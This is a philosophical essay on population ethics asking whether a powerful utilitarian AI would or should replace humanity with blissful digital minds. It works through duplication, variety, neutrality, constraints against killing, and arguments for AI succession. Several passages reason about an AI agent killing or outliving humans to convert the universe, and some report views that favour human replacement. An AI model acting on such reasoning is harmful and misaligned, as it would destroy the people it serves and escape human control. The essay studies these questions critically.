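Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a thesis he calls "Duplication". The opposing thesis, "Unification", is that there is only one experience. If Unification is true, a trillion identical minds watching identical sunsets have one experience between them. Running a blissful program twice would then be pointless, and most of a universe of identical minds would be wasted. The dispute is about how much experience there is, which is a separate question from whether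 the two brains belong to one person or two.

If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Torturing someone would also add no pain if a brain in exactly the same state existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this implausible, and he thinks the problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggest. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, no matter what we do, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

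Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the universe is infinite and the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7, and a few people with faulty instruments get 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. But if identical experiences count only once, there is one of each possible experience of reading 2.7 and one of each of reading 3.1. There is no reason to expect more experiences of reading 2.7 than of reading 3.1, so the reading is no longer evidence of the temperature.

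Bostrom also argues that if Unification were true, your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists in a distant galaxy.

Bruno (2008), writing on a mailing list, called the argument from an infinite universe wishful thinking. He thought ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are still rarer than others. He is right that an unwelcome conclusion can be true. But Bostrom thinks the question of whether there are one or two experiences gets part of its meaning from its implications for ethics and evidence, so it makes sense to judge the answers by those implications. And if it matters how common a history is, then copies seem to matter.

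The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) asks you to imagine lying unconscious next to a duplicate of yourself while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. At no stage do you seem to switch places with the duplicate, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that you occupy both places and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom responds to a similar case by calling it a puzzle about personal identity. There can still be two streams of experience at every moment, one for each lump of brain matter, however we describe the exchange.

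Duplication also has odd implications. Suppose a computer made of copper wire runs a conscious mind, and someone splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin insulating sheet. There are now two computers running the same program and, according to Bostrom, two streams of experience. The insulation prevents current from crossing between the halves of a wire to get around an obstacle, so each half can respond separately to its own inputs. It seems surprising that a sheet of insulation could double the amount of bliss. If it does, a maker of hedonium should use the thinnest circuits that work, because thick wires waste copper that could be used for another mind. Bostrom also argues that in some cases, such as when components are unreliable, the number of identical experiences can be a fraction.

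Two identical experiences may not be worth twice as much as one. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that humanity lives in a simulation, with a hundred identical copies running in different places. The operators have almost run out of money. They can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or they can take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so a utilitarian who gives full weight to every copy should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain. Dai thinks the same intuition explains why people find little value in an AI filling the universe with copies of one blissful mind.

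The preference might have little to do with copies, though. Many people would probably also choose to save one civilization for certain if all hundred were different, because they want above all to avoid losing everything. A commenter on Dai's post offered a case that involves no risk. There are nine copies of Bob and one Alice, all equally well off, and eight of the ten have to die. Almost everyone would keep Alice and one Bob rather than pick the eight at random.

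It is harder to believe that extra copies of a mind matter less when those copies are suffering. A commenter on the same post thought that fifty copies of a mind being tortured were no worse than one, and others disagreed. Someone who thinks a second torture matters fully but a second bliss hardly matters would have to explain the difference. Chisholm's principle might help, since it concerns combinations of goods and doesn't imply that repeated suffering is less bad.

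But refusing to count exact copies would barely inconvenience a maker of hedonium. Suppose that each mind has a hundred small details that can go either way without affecting its bliss, such as whether a background hum is slightly higher or lower. This allows for

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

blissful minds, no two of which are exactly alike. To rule out such a universe, one would have to discount minds that are merely very similar.

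Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a way to weigh minds by how similar they are. It relies on algorithmic probability, which is the chance that a computer running a random program will produce a given output. Outputs that short programs can produce are more probable, because a random program is more likely to be a particular short one than a particular long one. Leuenberger derives how much weight an agent in mental state $a$ should give to the welfare of a mind in state $b$:

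$$w(b \mid a) \propto 2^{-K(b \mid a)}, \text{ roughly}$$

Here $K(b \mid a)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. Every additional bit halves the weight, so a mind that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. There is no practical way to calculate these lengths yet, and Leuenberger leaves finding good approximations to future research.

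This proposal does not reward variety. An agent gives the most weight to minds like its own and then adds up the weighted welfare. A human who followed the formula might favour other humans, but an AI might favour minds that resemble an AI. Since a bare blissful mind may also take very few bits to describe, its simplicity could give it more weight than a human, whichever agent applies the formula. The sum includes each possible mental state once, so exact copies matter only indirectly. Having many copies of a state may make it easier to find in the universe and so increase its weight.

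Leuenberger also suggests that engineers could run digital minds on hardware from which only a very long program could extract their mental states. He thinks these minds would have no conscious experience, so humans could give them almost no weight and exploit them. But it is hard to see why the length of that program should determine whether the minds suffer.

### How much of the universe humans would get

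A simple model can show how far a preference for variety would help humans. Suppose that $n_k$ lives of kind $k$ are together worth $a_k\sqrt{n_k}$, so four lives of the same kind are worth only twice as much as one. The values of different kinds add up as usual. A life of kind $k$ costs $c_k$ units of resources, and the agent has $R$ units. It therefore wants to maximize

$$\sum_k a_k \sqrt{n_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k = R$$

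In the best allocation, the last unit of resources must add the same amount of value whichever kind it goes to. Otherwise the agent could do better by moving a unit from one kind to another. The last unit spent on kind $k$ adds $a_k / (2c_k\sqrt{n_k})$. Setting this equal to a constant $\lambda$ gives

$$\sqrt{n_k} = \frac{a_k}{2\lambda c_k} \quad \text{and so} \quad c_k n_k = \frac{1}{4\lambda^2} \cdot \frac{a_k^2}{c_k}$$

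The share of resources that goes to each kind is therefore proportional to $a_k^2/c_k$.

Suppose there are two kinds of minds, bliss minds with $a = 10$ and $c = 1$, and humans with $a = 1$ and $c = 100$. Bliss minds then get 10,000 times the resources humans get, so humans get about 0.01% of the total, and there are a million bliss minds for every human.

A human share of 0.01% would still be two million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, far more than anyone needs. The bigger problem is that bliss minds are probably not the only alternative to us. If a million further kinds of minds are just as good and need just as few resources, the human share falls to about one part in ten billion, or two galaxies. If there are $2^{100}$ such kinds, the human share of $10^{22}$ stars is less than a trillionth of one star. If that star were like the Sun, our share of its light would be less than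 a five-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Humans could get a larger share if a human life were worth more. For humans to get half of the universe, the first human life would have to be worth ten times as much as the first bliss mind if there were only one kind of bliss mind, and about 10,000 times as much if there were a million and one kinds.

The square root is only one way to represent a preference for variety. It is infinitely steep at zero, so every kind gets something, even if only enough for a thousandth of a human. Suppose instead that $n_k$ lives of kind $k$ are worth $a_k \log(1 + n_k)$. The first resources spent on a human life then add 1/100 per unit, while another bliss mind adds $10/(1 + n)$ when there are already $n$ of them. The agent therefore spends nothing on humans until there are 999 bliss minds, so humans get nothing if it has fewer than 999 units of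 resources.

With more resources, however, humans do better under the logarithm, because the value of additional bliss minds falls faster. The table allows only whole numbers of humans. Its last column shows the share that humans approach as resources grow.

| Value of $n$ lives | Kinds of bliss minds | Resources needed before the first human | Human share with vast resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | about 250,000 | 0.01% |
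| $a\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000,001 | about 250 billion | 0.00000001% |
| $a\log(1+n)$ | 1 | about 1,500 | 9% |
| $a\log(1+n)$ | 1,000,001 | about 1.4 billion | 0.00001% |

When there are many kinds of minds to choose from, both rules exclude uniform hedonium. The universe could be full of creatures as different from one another as whales and spiders. But the rules give humans a claim only as one kind among many, and one that needs a lot of resources. The strength of that claim depends mostly on how many other kinds there are.

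### What counts as a different kind

The number of kinds depends on where we draw the lines between them. Suppose we count each of 10,000 human cultures as a separate kind, with the same values of $a$ and $c$ as before. Under the square root rule, the cultures together now get half of the universe instead of 0.01%, as much as a single kind of bliss mind, even though nothing about the humans has changed. Someone else could divide the bliss minds in the same way.

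If any difference, however small, counts as variety, then variety is trivially easy to produce. A library in which every book is *Middlemarch* with a different comma missing has no duplicates, but nobody would praise its range. Anyone who values variety therefore has to say which differences matter and how much.

Information theory seems to offer a neutral way to measure how different two minds are. Leuenberger mentions a distance based on the length of the shortest program that turns a description of one mind into a description of the other. It is close to zero for minds that are almost identical and close to one for minds with nothing in common. The results might depend on how finely we describe the minds, but Leuenberger argues that this matters less than one might fear, at least for his own weights. He argues that their ratios stay about the same whether we describe minds molecule by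 molecule or as networks, provided that the minds run on the same type of hardware and remain distinct in the coarser description.

But this kind of measure can't distinguish interesting differences from noise. If a designer gives each blissful mind its own list of a billion random digits to store, the minds may score as almost completely different even if they all feel exactly the same.

One could count only differences in what the minds experience. This would exclude the random digits, but it probably wouldn't favour humans. Most people have three types of colour receptors in their eyes, and a designed mind could have the equivalent of three hundred. It could have senses as different from sight as sight is from smell, and emotions that nobody has ever felt. Human experience might be a small part of what is possible, and a designer looking for variety would then put most of its effort into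 making other kinds of minds.

If the categories are broader, fewer of them compete with ours, but humans have to share a category with more kinds of minds. If there are just two categories, minds that feel only bliss and minds that have friends, projects and sorrows, the second needs members, but the agent could fill it with designed minds that take fewer resources than we do. Humans do best if the categories are narrow around us and broad everywhere else, but it is hard to think of a reason to draw them that way other than that humans are drawing them.

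### Simulated cultures and actual history

Human culture may be a more promising source of distinctive value than human biology. A designed mind is unlikely to come up with the blues or Passover by chance. But a designer that knows about them could simulate people who have them. Suppose a simulated human life is worth as much as a biological one but uses 1 unit of resources instead of 100. If simulated and biological humans count as the same kind, the square root rule raises the share that goes to human lives from 0.01% to about 1%, and all of it goes to the simulations. Biological humans would keep their 0.01% only if they counted as a separate kind.

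Simulated minds might count as separate from their historical counterparts if tiny differences matter. Leuenberger points out that even a very advanced civilization couldn't simulate every physical event in its own past, so its simulations would have to take shortcuts. If physics is deterministic, most simulated minds would then have no exact counterpart in real history, although nobody in the simulation could tell. But these differences are as small as a missing comma, and they are hardly what people mean when they say the universe would be poorer without human culture.

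An agent that valued variety would also want cultures beyond those that exist. It could simulate a Rome that never fell, or a people who never invented writing and passed on all their learning through dance. The more it valued cultural variety, the smaller the share of all cultures that actual human ones would make up.

A simulation can't have the same past as the thing it copies. A perfect replica of Venice did not grow over a thousand years in a lagoon, and refugees from the mainland did not build its first houses. If kinds depend on history, the replica and the city are of different kinds even if no visitor can tell them apart. But then every chip in a galaxy of hedonium is also unique, since a particular machine made it from a particular rock. If Venice's past matters and the chip's does not, it must be because of what happened in Venice. Whether such a past makes something irreplaceable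 is a separate question from whether it adds variety.

If what matters is how varied the universe is over all of time, humans have already made most of their contribution. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. Under the square root rule, the first human life was worth 1, but another one now adds only about 0.0000016, whereas the first mind of a new kind could add 10. The agent would therefore have much more reason to create something new than to keep humanity going. Requiring variety at each particular time would avoid this, but variety in a symphony doesn't work that way. A slow movement makes the whole symphony better even though it ends before the finale begins.

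Valuing variety across space raises a similar problem. Bostrom thinks the universe is probably infinite and contains every possible human brain state. If so, it contains every kind of human mind many times over, and converting the Earth into maximally happy minds would leave the universe as a whole as varied as before.

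## Whether new minds can make up for the loss of existing people

The most obvious objection to conversion is that it would kill eight billion people. A preference for variety may give an agent a reason to keep some humans, but not to keep any particular person alive. On the total view, people's deaths are a loss only because of the welfare they would otherwise have had. Suppose a woman of 40 has 40 good years ahead of her. If someone kills her painlessly and creates a person who gets 40 equally good years, total welfare is the same as if she had lived, leaving aside any grief or fear. If the new person gets 41 such years, the total view implies that the exchange makes the world better. Philosophers call this implication replaceability.

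Critical-level utilitarianism makes replacement harder to justify, because a new life counts only for its welfare above the critical level. If that level is worth ten good years, the new person needs 50 good years to make up for the woman's lost 40. But someone designing blissful minds could easily give them that much welfare.

### The world destruction argument

Negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimize suffering, seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead don't suffer. Many philosophers reject it for that reason. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that ordinary utilitarianism is no better off, because it implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth if sentient machines or genetically modified beings with slightly more total welfare took our place. This holds even if the Earth has become a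 paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described the problem in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since.

Knutsson concludes only that defenders of utilitarianism can't dismiss the negative version for recommending mass murder, not that utilitarianism is false. But anyone who is sure that killing everyone would be wrong can use his argument against both theories.

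One reply Knutsson considers is that killing everyone might not be so terrible if our successors were wonderful. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and thinks humans should step down in favour of beings who can live far better lives. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. Someone could be content to have robots instead of grandchildren and still object to being killed. Knutsson adds that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone. Creating more happiness doesn't seem like a good enough reason to kill.

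Another reply is that killing everyone is unlikely to have the best consequences in real life. Utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who have other values, and a failed attempt to build a utilitarian AI could prevent vast happiness or even create vast suffering. Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best by utilitarian standards. But these considerations matter mostly to agents who might fail, and Bostrom's AI is supposed to be powerful enough to have little to fear from anyone and competent enough to build what it intends.

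Indirect utilitarians hold that people usually do the most good by following firm rules, such as a rule against killing, instead of calculating the consequences of each act. Knutsson objects that killing everyone could still be the right act by the theory's own standard, even if a person with the best habits would never do it. The best habits may also differ from person to person. A president, for example, might need to be ready to do things that nobody else should consider. The case for rules is even weaker for a superintelligent AI, since people need rules largely because they predict consequences poorly and easily deceive themselves.

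### People as containers

The philosopher Tom Regan said that utilitarians see individuals as cups and welfare as the liquid inside them. On this view only the liquid has value, so breaking a cup does no harm if another holds just as much. Many people think the view is wrong because it makes people replaceable. A person seems to matter in herself, and not only as a container for welfare.

Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately and still trade one person's welfare against another's. Someone who swaps one ten-pound note for another has nothing to regret, because she only wanted ten pounds. But a father who can save either one of his children or the other two may save the two and still grieve for the third, because he wanted each of them to live.

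This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must be indifferent between people, but it doesn't change which outcome ranks highest. An agent that cared about all eight billion people separately could regret the loss of each one and still convert the Earth.

If an agent promotes welfare out of concern for each individual, it clearly fails a living person when it lets them die, but it seems to fail nobody if it never creates a blissful mind.

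### Neutrality about new people

In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many people reason this way about having children. A couple who decide against it because they prefer a quiet life don't seem to be doing anything wrong, or even to be ignoring a reason to have a child who would be happy. If Narveson is right, the happiness of new minds cannot make up for killing anyone.

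Johann Frick defends a similar view by comparing people to promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but no reason to make promises just so that she can keep them. Frick thinks we likewise have reason to make people's lives go well if they exist, but that this gives us no reason to create them. The comparison also explains why it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer, since that resembles making a promise one can't keep.

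The asymmetry is the view that miserable new lives make the world worse, but happy ones don't make it better. In its strict form, only miserable new lives count. In a milder form, happy new lives can offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that.

To see what these views imply, suppose that people alive today have 8 units of welfare ahead of them. If humanity continues, future people will have good lives worth 95 units and bad lives worth −5. Hedonium is worth a million units, or 100 less if the agent waits for people alive today to live out their lives. The table shows the value of three plans.

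| View | Humanity continues | Kill everyone and convert | Wait, then convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 98 | 1,000,000 | 999,908 |
| New lives never count | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only bad new lives count | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Good new lives only offset bad ones | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Unlike the total view, the other three views rank sparing the living above killing them. But none of them ranks a future with human descendants above one in which the last humans die of old age and the agent then converts everything. If only bad new lives count, the descendants make things worse, because some of them will be unhappy, while none of the blissful minds will be. If future misery came to 10 units instead of 5, that view would favour killing everyone now over letting humanity continue, though a powerful agent could presumably prevent the misery instead. Some philosophers have argued for similar reasons that the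 asymmetry favours human extinction, but Frick disputes this.

Frick's account is about reasons for action, so it may not rank these worlds at all. An agent that followed it would have reason to look after the living and no reason to build hedonium. But the agent would also have no reason to ensure that the living have descendants, except insofar as the living want them.

The table also treats a good new life as worth exactly zero, which leads to a contradiction. Suppose that adding a mind called Super Siri leaves the world exactly as good as before, whether her welfare is 1 or 100. Then the two resulting worlds must be equally good, although she is much better off in the second. Hong (2024) uses a similar argument in *Group prioritarianism* to show that strict versions of neutrality must treat worlds with different populations as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are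 not equally good. This avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback. A world where everyone has died to make room for hedonium contains different minds from a world that spares us, so on the strict view it is neither better nor worse.

A less strict view is that adding people is neutral within some range of well-being. According to *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, the philosopher John Broome left open whether this range has an upper limit. If it does, we have a moral reason to create people whose lives are good enough to exceed it. Minds designed to be blissful would be the most likely to exceed it, so we would again have a moral reason to convert the universe into them.

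### Climate change and later generations

Strict neutrality has implausible implications for ordinary policy too. Suppose we can use up natural resources now, which benefits us slightly but leaves people two centuries from now with mediocre lives. If we conserve the resources instead, people then will have very good lives. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so entirely different people will exist under each policy. Nobody in the mediocre future is worse off because of our choice, since they would not otherwise have existed. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, using up the resources does not make the outcome worse, yet surely we ought to conserve them.

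Shulman and Bostrom reject strict views for this reason, citing climate change. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers replies that they conclude this too quickly, because one could give up the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone and still hold that creating happy people is neutral.

One view is that we have no reason to create people, but if new people will exist anyway, it is better for happier ones to exist. This gives the right answer about climate policy. But it also implies that if the next generation will exist anyway, an agent choosing between eight billion human children and eight billion much happier designed minds should choose the designed minds. Someone could compare human children only with other human children, but would then have to explain what is special about being human.

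Treating the creation of minds as morally neutral also does little to protect existing people once the new minds exist. Suppose that an agent creates one super-beneficiary, which is permissible if doing so is neutral. The new mind's welfare now counts because it exists. If the agent adds up the welfare of everyone who exists, and this mind can keep benefiting from more resources, the agent should give it everything that humans live on. The agent would follow the theory at each step and end up killing everyone for the sake of a mind it did not have to create. To avoid this, the agent would have to refuse to create such a mind, or give less weight to its welfare because it came later.

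### What people think about adding lives

Neutrality may not be common sense, though philosophers often treat it that way. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 American participants. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated how adding one person would change it, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. In a second experiment, with 369 people, the averages for the happy and unhappy person were 5.64 and 2.38 when the world started empty, and 4.74 and 3.14 when it already had ten billion neutral inhabitants.

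Participants thus thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse, which fits neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. They gave more weight to suffering, however, when they judged whole populations. When told that happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, they thought on average that about 62% of people had to be happy for a world to be better than nothing, although the most common answer was 51%. People may be stricter about bringing a world into existence. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted roughly a hundred happy lives for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. Hedonium would meet even this standard, since none of its minds would be unhappy.

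Participants didn't want happy populations to be as large as possible, though. They preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Caviola and colleagues had told them that overpopulation would not be a problem, but some worried about crowding anyway. Participants also preferred a thousand people at maximum happiness to a billion who were half as happy. Hedonium would have higher total and average happiness than humanity, so this concern for the average doesn't count against filling the universe with it.

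In the experiments, no one had to die to make room for someone else. A person can think that a happy baby makes the world better without thinking that it makes up for killing someone. So the results are evidence against the claim that new happiness counts for nothing, but they don't show that people accept replaceability.

### Giving existing people extra weight

A natural compromise counts the welfare of new minds but gives existing people more weight. This fits the experiments and avoids the conclusion that a wonderful future is worth nothing. But if value is additive, the extra weight has to be enormous.

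Suppose that the agent could support only eight billion blissful minds around each star, and that each of them gains no more from existing than a living person gains from survival. If living people count a million times as much as new minds, the hedonium around a million stars is worth as much as all of humanity. In general, with a multiplier of $M$, converting all $10^{22}$ reachable stars is better than saving everyone alive if

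$$M \times 8 \times 10^9 < 10^{22} \times 8 \times 10^9$$

which is true for every $M$ below $10^{22}$. For any larger multiplier, there is a number of minds per star that would outweigh it, and the Sun alone could probably support far more than eight billion.

One could multiply the weight of existing people's interests by a number so large that no feasible amount of hedonium would outweigh us. But the multiplier would apply to trivial interests as well. If a lifetime of torture is ten billion times as bad as a pinprick, then with a multiplier of $10^{22}$, sparing one living person a pinprick would be as important as sparing a trillion future people a lifetime of torture.

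A modest multiplier protects existing people better if the agent can leave them the resources they live on and convert everything else. The agent then only needs to compare those people with the hedonium that their own resources would yield. At the hypothetical ratio of 120 to 1 from Shulman and Bostrom's example, a multiplier of 121 is enough to let them keep those resources. This protection ends when they die, however, because their grandchildren don't exist yet and get no extra weight.

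It also fails if sparing people puts the project at any risk. With a multiplier of a million, humanity is worth $10^{-16}$ of what is at stake. The agent should then kill everyone if this raises its chance of converting the reachable universe by more than one in ten quadrillion. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that attacks utilitarians in the AI industry, raises a similar worry about human decision-makers. Someone may sincerely want to reserve a share of the universe for humans, but nobody can control outcomes that precisely, and a utilitarian who has to choose may accept a risk of human extinction.

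The commentary instead recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why a mother may put her own child first. But if distant minds count at all, enough of them can still outweigh her child. If a blissful mind counts a trillionth as much as a neighbour, the $8 \times 10^{31}$ minds in the example count as much as 80 billion billion neighbours. It is also unclear who an AI would be most closely connected to, and it might be other AIs.

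### Converting the universe for the living

Even if new minds count for nothing and the agent cares only about people alive now, it might still convert most of the universe for their benefit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or two and a half for each person.

People might not have much use for the extra resources. Mathers reports that Shulman and Bostrom tentatively suggest that humans with 0.01% of the resources in a world of digital minds might get 90% of the benefit of having everything. But the remaining 99.99% would give them the last 10%, and using it this way would not come at the expense of anyone else's welfare. Mathers also points out that Bostrom had earlier speculated about resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being. An agent could use the extra matter to keep people alive for as long as possible, to expand their minds, or to run them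 on computers at high speed (though more subjective time may not mean more welfare).

How this universe would look depends on what is good for people. If hedonism is true, the agent should turn each person into the most blissful mind they could become without ceasing to exist. If satisfying people's desires is what matters, the agent should give them the lives they want, whether that means staying in a village and keeping bees or having a larger mind. In either case, there might eventually be nothing recognizably human left, even though nobody had died.

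What counts as survival is especially important for uploading. If a digital copy of a man's brain is still him, moving him to a computer could save resources and give him a much longer life. But if the copy is somebody else, destroying the original brain kills him. An agent that cared only about existing people would then have replaced one of them with a new mind, which it was supposed to avoid.

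### Priority for groups

Hong's approach protects humanity rather than individual humans. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing one human with these ten would raise both total and average well-being. Prioritarians would also consider it an improvement, because even with extra weight for the worse off, the ten minds add more value than the one human. If every such replacement makes the world better, then the best outcome is to replace people one at a time until no humans are left.

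Hong wants to resist this conclusion while still holding that only welfare has value. His theory, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to worse-off groups. To motivate it, he imagines a choice between a nature reserve and a mall. The reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while the mall would give 1,000 people 1 unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would prefer the reserve.

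If the value of a group's welfare is the square root of its total welfare, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources and the super-beneficiaries the rest. If it is the logarithm, each group gets half, no matter how efficient the super-beneficiaries are. As with variety, the result depends heavily on how many groups there are. Hong suggests using groups that help explain large differences in well-being, but leaves a full theory of groups to others.

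Counting groups separately could make it worthwhile to create new ones. Suppose someone divides a society with 1,000 units of welfare into two equal groups by oppressing bald people very slightly. Under the square root rule, the society's value rises from 31.6 to almost 44.7. To avoid this absurd result, Hong holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable. He accepts that this also has an unattractive implication, since it means that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

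The theory therefore ranks a world that humans share with super-beneficiaries above one in which the super-beneficiaries have taken everything, but it doesn't rank a world with only humans above the shared one. It also doesn't protect the people now alive. Hong's basic version adds up the welfare within each group, so the agent could replace all of them with slightly happier humans.

### A constraint against killing

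All these views are attempts to show that conversion would not be the best outcome. One can also accept that it would be best but deny that anyone may bring it about. Most people think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give her organs to five others, even though five deaths are worse than one. If there is such a constraint against killing, it forbids killing eight billion people to make room for happier minds, however many there would be.

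This may be the simplest reason to think that morality does not require killing everyone, and it doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. But it rules out only killing as a way to reach a universe without humans. The agent could instead wait for the living to die, as in the last column of the table. It could also persuade people not to have children, or make life without children so pleasant that few people have any.

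A ban on killing also leaves open how much of their resources people may keep. Shulman and Bostrom state that, on theories with such constraints, people have no duty to give their resources to whoever would benefit most. Mathers is less certain, because at least one philosopher has argued that such a theory can demand as much giving as utilitarianism does. He guesses that it would not require people to give everything to super-beneficiaries, who are unlikely to die or suffer seriously without those resources.

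Many philosophers who accept a constraint against killing think it can be overridden when enough is at stake. They might allow killing one innocent person to save a million. If the happiness of new minds counts in the same way as lives saved, creating hedonium on a cosmic scale would exceed any ordinary threshold for overriding the constraint. But one can hold that killing is justified only to prevent terrible harm, in which case no amount of added happiness would justify it.

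## Whether relationships, cultures and humanity can be replaced by something better

A ban on killing would still allow humans to die out peacefully, with the last of us dying of old age. Some people think this would be a good way for humanity to end. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that once we can design artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and take fewer resources, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

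### The case for stepping aside

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. These artificial minds could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our flaws, such as ageing, insatiable desires and cruelty to one another.

Shiller adds to these assumptions the moral principle that we should make a modest sacrifice when it would leave later generations far better off, even if different individuals will then exist. Many people accept only a duty not to leave later generations worse off, which forbids ruining the climate for a small economic gain. Shiller argues that we must accept both duties or neither. Since each policy leads to different people, a duty not to lower well-being can only be a duty not to choose the future with less of it,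 which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the future with more. He also says that most large policies have both good and bad effects in the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we might have to reject nearly all of them.

Shiller's argument assumes much less than Bostrom's. It doesn't depend on hedonism or the total view, since he leaves open why we have obligations to future generations. The replacement he describes also involves no force. People might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation might be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", not that humanity would be doing wrong by carrying on.

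Some object that struggle and failure give human lives depth. Shiller grants that this may be true, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the right amount of misery, and he argues that a designer could give artificial minds whatever obstacles are best for them. Others object that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects that starting afresh would be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and he notes that improved humans would still need food and land. For people who value human diversity, he would allow a "token number" of humans to live in small communities.

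Later advocates of AI successors often put less weight on happiness. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future in our place. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody governs the world as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain power and resources. Sutton suggested that people could choose to see these beings as humanity's offspring.

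Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. The comparison with offspring is more interesting, but it supports replacement only from a human point of view. Parents are often delighted when their children surpass them, partly because the children are *theirs*. An impartial agent has no more reason to favour our offspring than anyone else's.

Shiller says a sceptic could reject his argument on three grounds: artificial minds may be impossible, we may owe future generations very little, or humans may have something that nothing else can replace. He can't see what that would be. One candidate is being a product of undirected nature, since no designed mind could be one, but he thinks it arbitrary to treat naturalness as especially important.

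### Cohen's defence of what already exists

Shiller looks for a quality that humans have and their successors would lack. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, suggests that no such quality is necessary. He defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist, and he did not mean conservatism in the party-political sense.

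Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing from valuing the value it contains. Suppose a museum director melts down a fine bronze statue to cast a slightly finer one, and has no regrets. She cares how much beauty the museum contains, but she values the old statue only for what it adds to that total. Cohen thinks this is a mistake, because if the statue is valuable in its own right, it deserves care as the particular thing it is.

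Cohen combines three ideas, according to Bader's (2013) review of his *Finding Oneself in the Other*. A thing has particular value as the particular valuable thing it is, and personal value because of its relation to someone. A chipped mug, for example, might have personal value for a woman whose grandfather drank from it. The third idea is that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes.

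Personal value gives an impartial agent no direct reason to keep the mug, although the agent may want to spare the woman's feelings. Particular value is a more promising defence of humanity because it seems to give anybody a reason to keep the statue, so it could affect which world is best. Whether it does depends on how the bias works. Existing things might have extra value, which an agent can add to its total, or respecting them might require us to keep them even if replacing them would make the world better. Bader thinks Cohen intends the first account.

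On that reading, an agent should replace a thing worth $x$ with one worth $y$ only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the extra value that the existing thing has as a particular. How large is it? Cohen declined to say. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect an account of how far this consideration should prevail when it conflicts with others.

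Suppose human civilization is worth 10 in itself, and whichever civilization exists gets an extra 5. The agent could replace humans with modest successors worth 14 or great successors worth 18.

| Civilization | Value in itself | Value while humans exist | Value once modest successors exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Modest successors | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Great successors | 18 | 18 | 18 |

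While humans exist, the agent should refuse to replace them with the modest successors but agree to replace them with the great ones. Cohen's bias therefore protects us only against slight improvements, when someone worried about conversion needs protection against large ones. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy that keeps a human alive could produce 120 times as much welfare in digital minds. At that ratio, existing humans would keep even the resources they live on only if their extra value were at least 119 times their ordinary value.

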